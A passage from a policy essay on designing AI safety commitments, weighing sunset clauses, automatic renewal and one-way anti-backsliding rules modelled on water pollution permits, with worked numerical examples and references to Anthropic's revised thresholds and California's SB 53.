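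Each renewal gives everyone a new chance to bargain. A developer can ask for weaker terms in return for its support, and a group with an unrelated demand can threaten to let the whole commitment lapse. As the chemical security rules showed, one determined opponent may be enough to cause a lapse. Frequent renewals also favour large AI companies, which can afford to keep sending lobbyists more easily than most of their critics can.

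The costs of arguing over renewal can outweigh the gain from an expiry date. In the three-year example, binding the developer for two years and then releasing it was 1.0 unit better than binding it for all three. If arguing over renewal at the end of the second year did more than 1.0 unit of harm, through delay or concessions, the permanent rule would have been better.

A commitment can come up for regular review without lapsing whenever people fail to agree. The Commission's power to amend the European threshold renews automatically unless either of two named bodies objects. American water pollution permits last at most five years, but a permit generally stays in force beyond that if the holder applied for a new one on time and the regulator has not finished its review. An AI commitment could use the same rule, so that neither the developer nor its opponents could gain by stalling.

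Some commitments are worth reopening, because the people who wrote a threshold in 2023 could not have known what models would be able to do in 2026. A sunset clause also gives advocates of stricter rules an opportunity, possibly their only one, to strengthen a commitment, although they risk losing the existing rule if they hold out for too much.

### Making promises easier to tighten than to loosen

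Water pollution law also offers a model for a one-way rule. Under the Clean Water Act's anti-backsliding rule, a regulator that renews a factory's permit generally cannot allow more pollution than the old permit did. There are exceptions, including some for important new information and for technical mistakes in the original permit. The old limit is therefore the default, and anyone who wants a weaker one has to show that an exception applies.

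For AI commitments, such a rule would respond to the evidence that developers tend to loosen them when revising them. It would still let a company add safeguards immediately in an emergency. Lotz reports that Amodei wants a similar arrangement between levels of government, with federal AI law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" that states could mostly exceed. SB 53 does the opposite within California, barring cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

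Outsiders cannot always tell whether a change makes a commitment stricter or looser. Anthropic's 2026 rewording of its threshold for advanced biological and chemical weapons, for example, seemed stricter in one respect and looser in another. A company could also pair a large weakening with a small improvement and call the whole change stricter. Anyone applying a one-way rule would need to assess each part of a change separately, and would sometimes block a package that made people safer overall.

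A one-way rule can also discourage experiments. Suppose a new safeguard costs 1 unit a year and has a 30 percent chance of working, in which case it prevents 3 units of harm a year. If the company can drop the safeguard after a year if it fails, trying it for up to five years has an expected net benefit of 2.3 units. If the company has to keep it for all five years even if it fails, the expected net loss is 0.5 units, so a sensible company would not try it.

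Anthropic presented its 14-day wait as an experiment, and it might have been less willing to try it if it could never shorten the wait. A one-way rule could allow for this by leaving a new safeguard easy to remove for its first year and protecting it only after that. The company would have to announce the trial and its end date in advance, since otherwise it could drop any safeguard by claiming it was an experiment.
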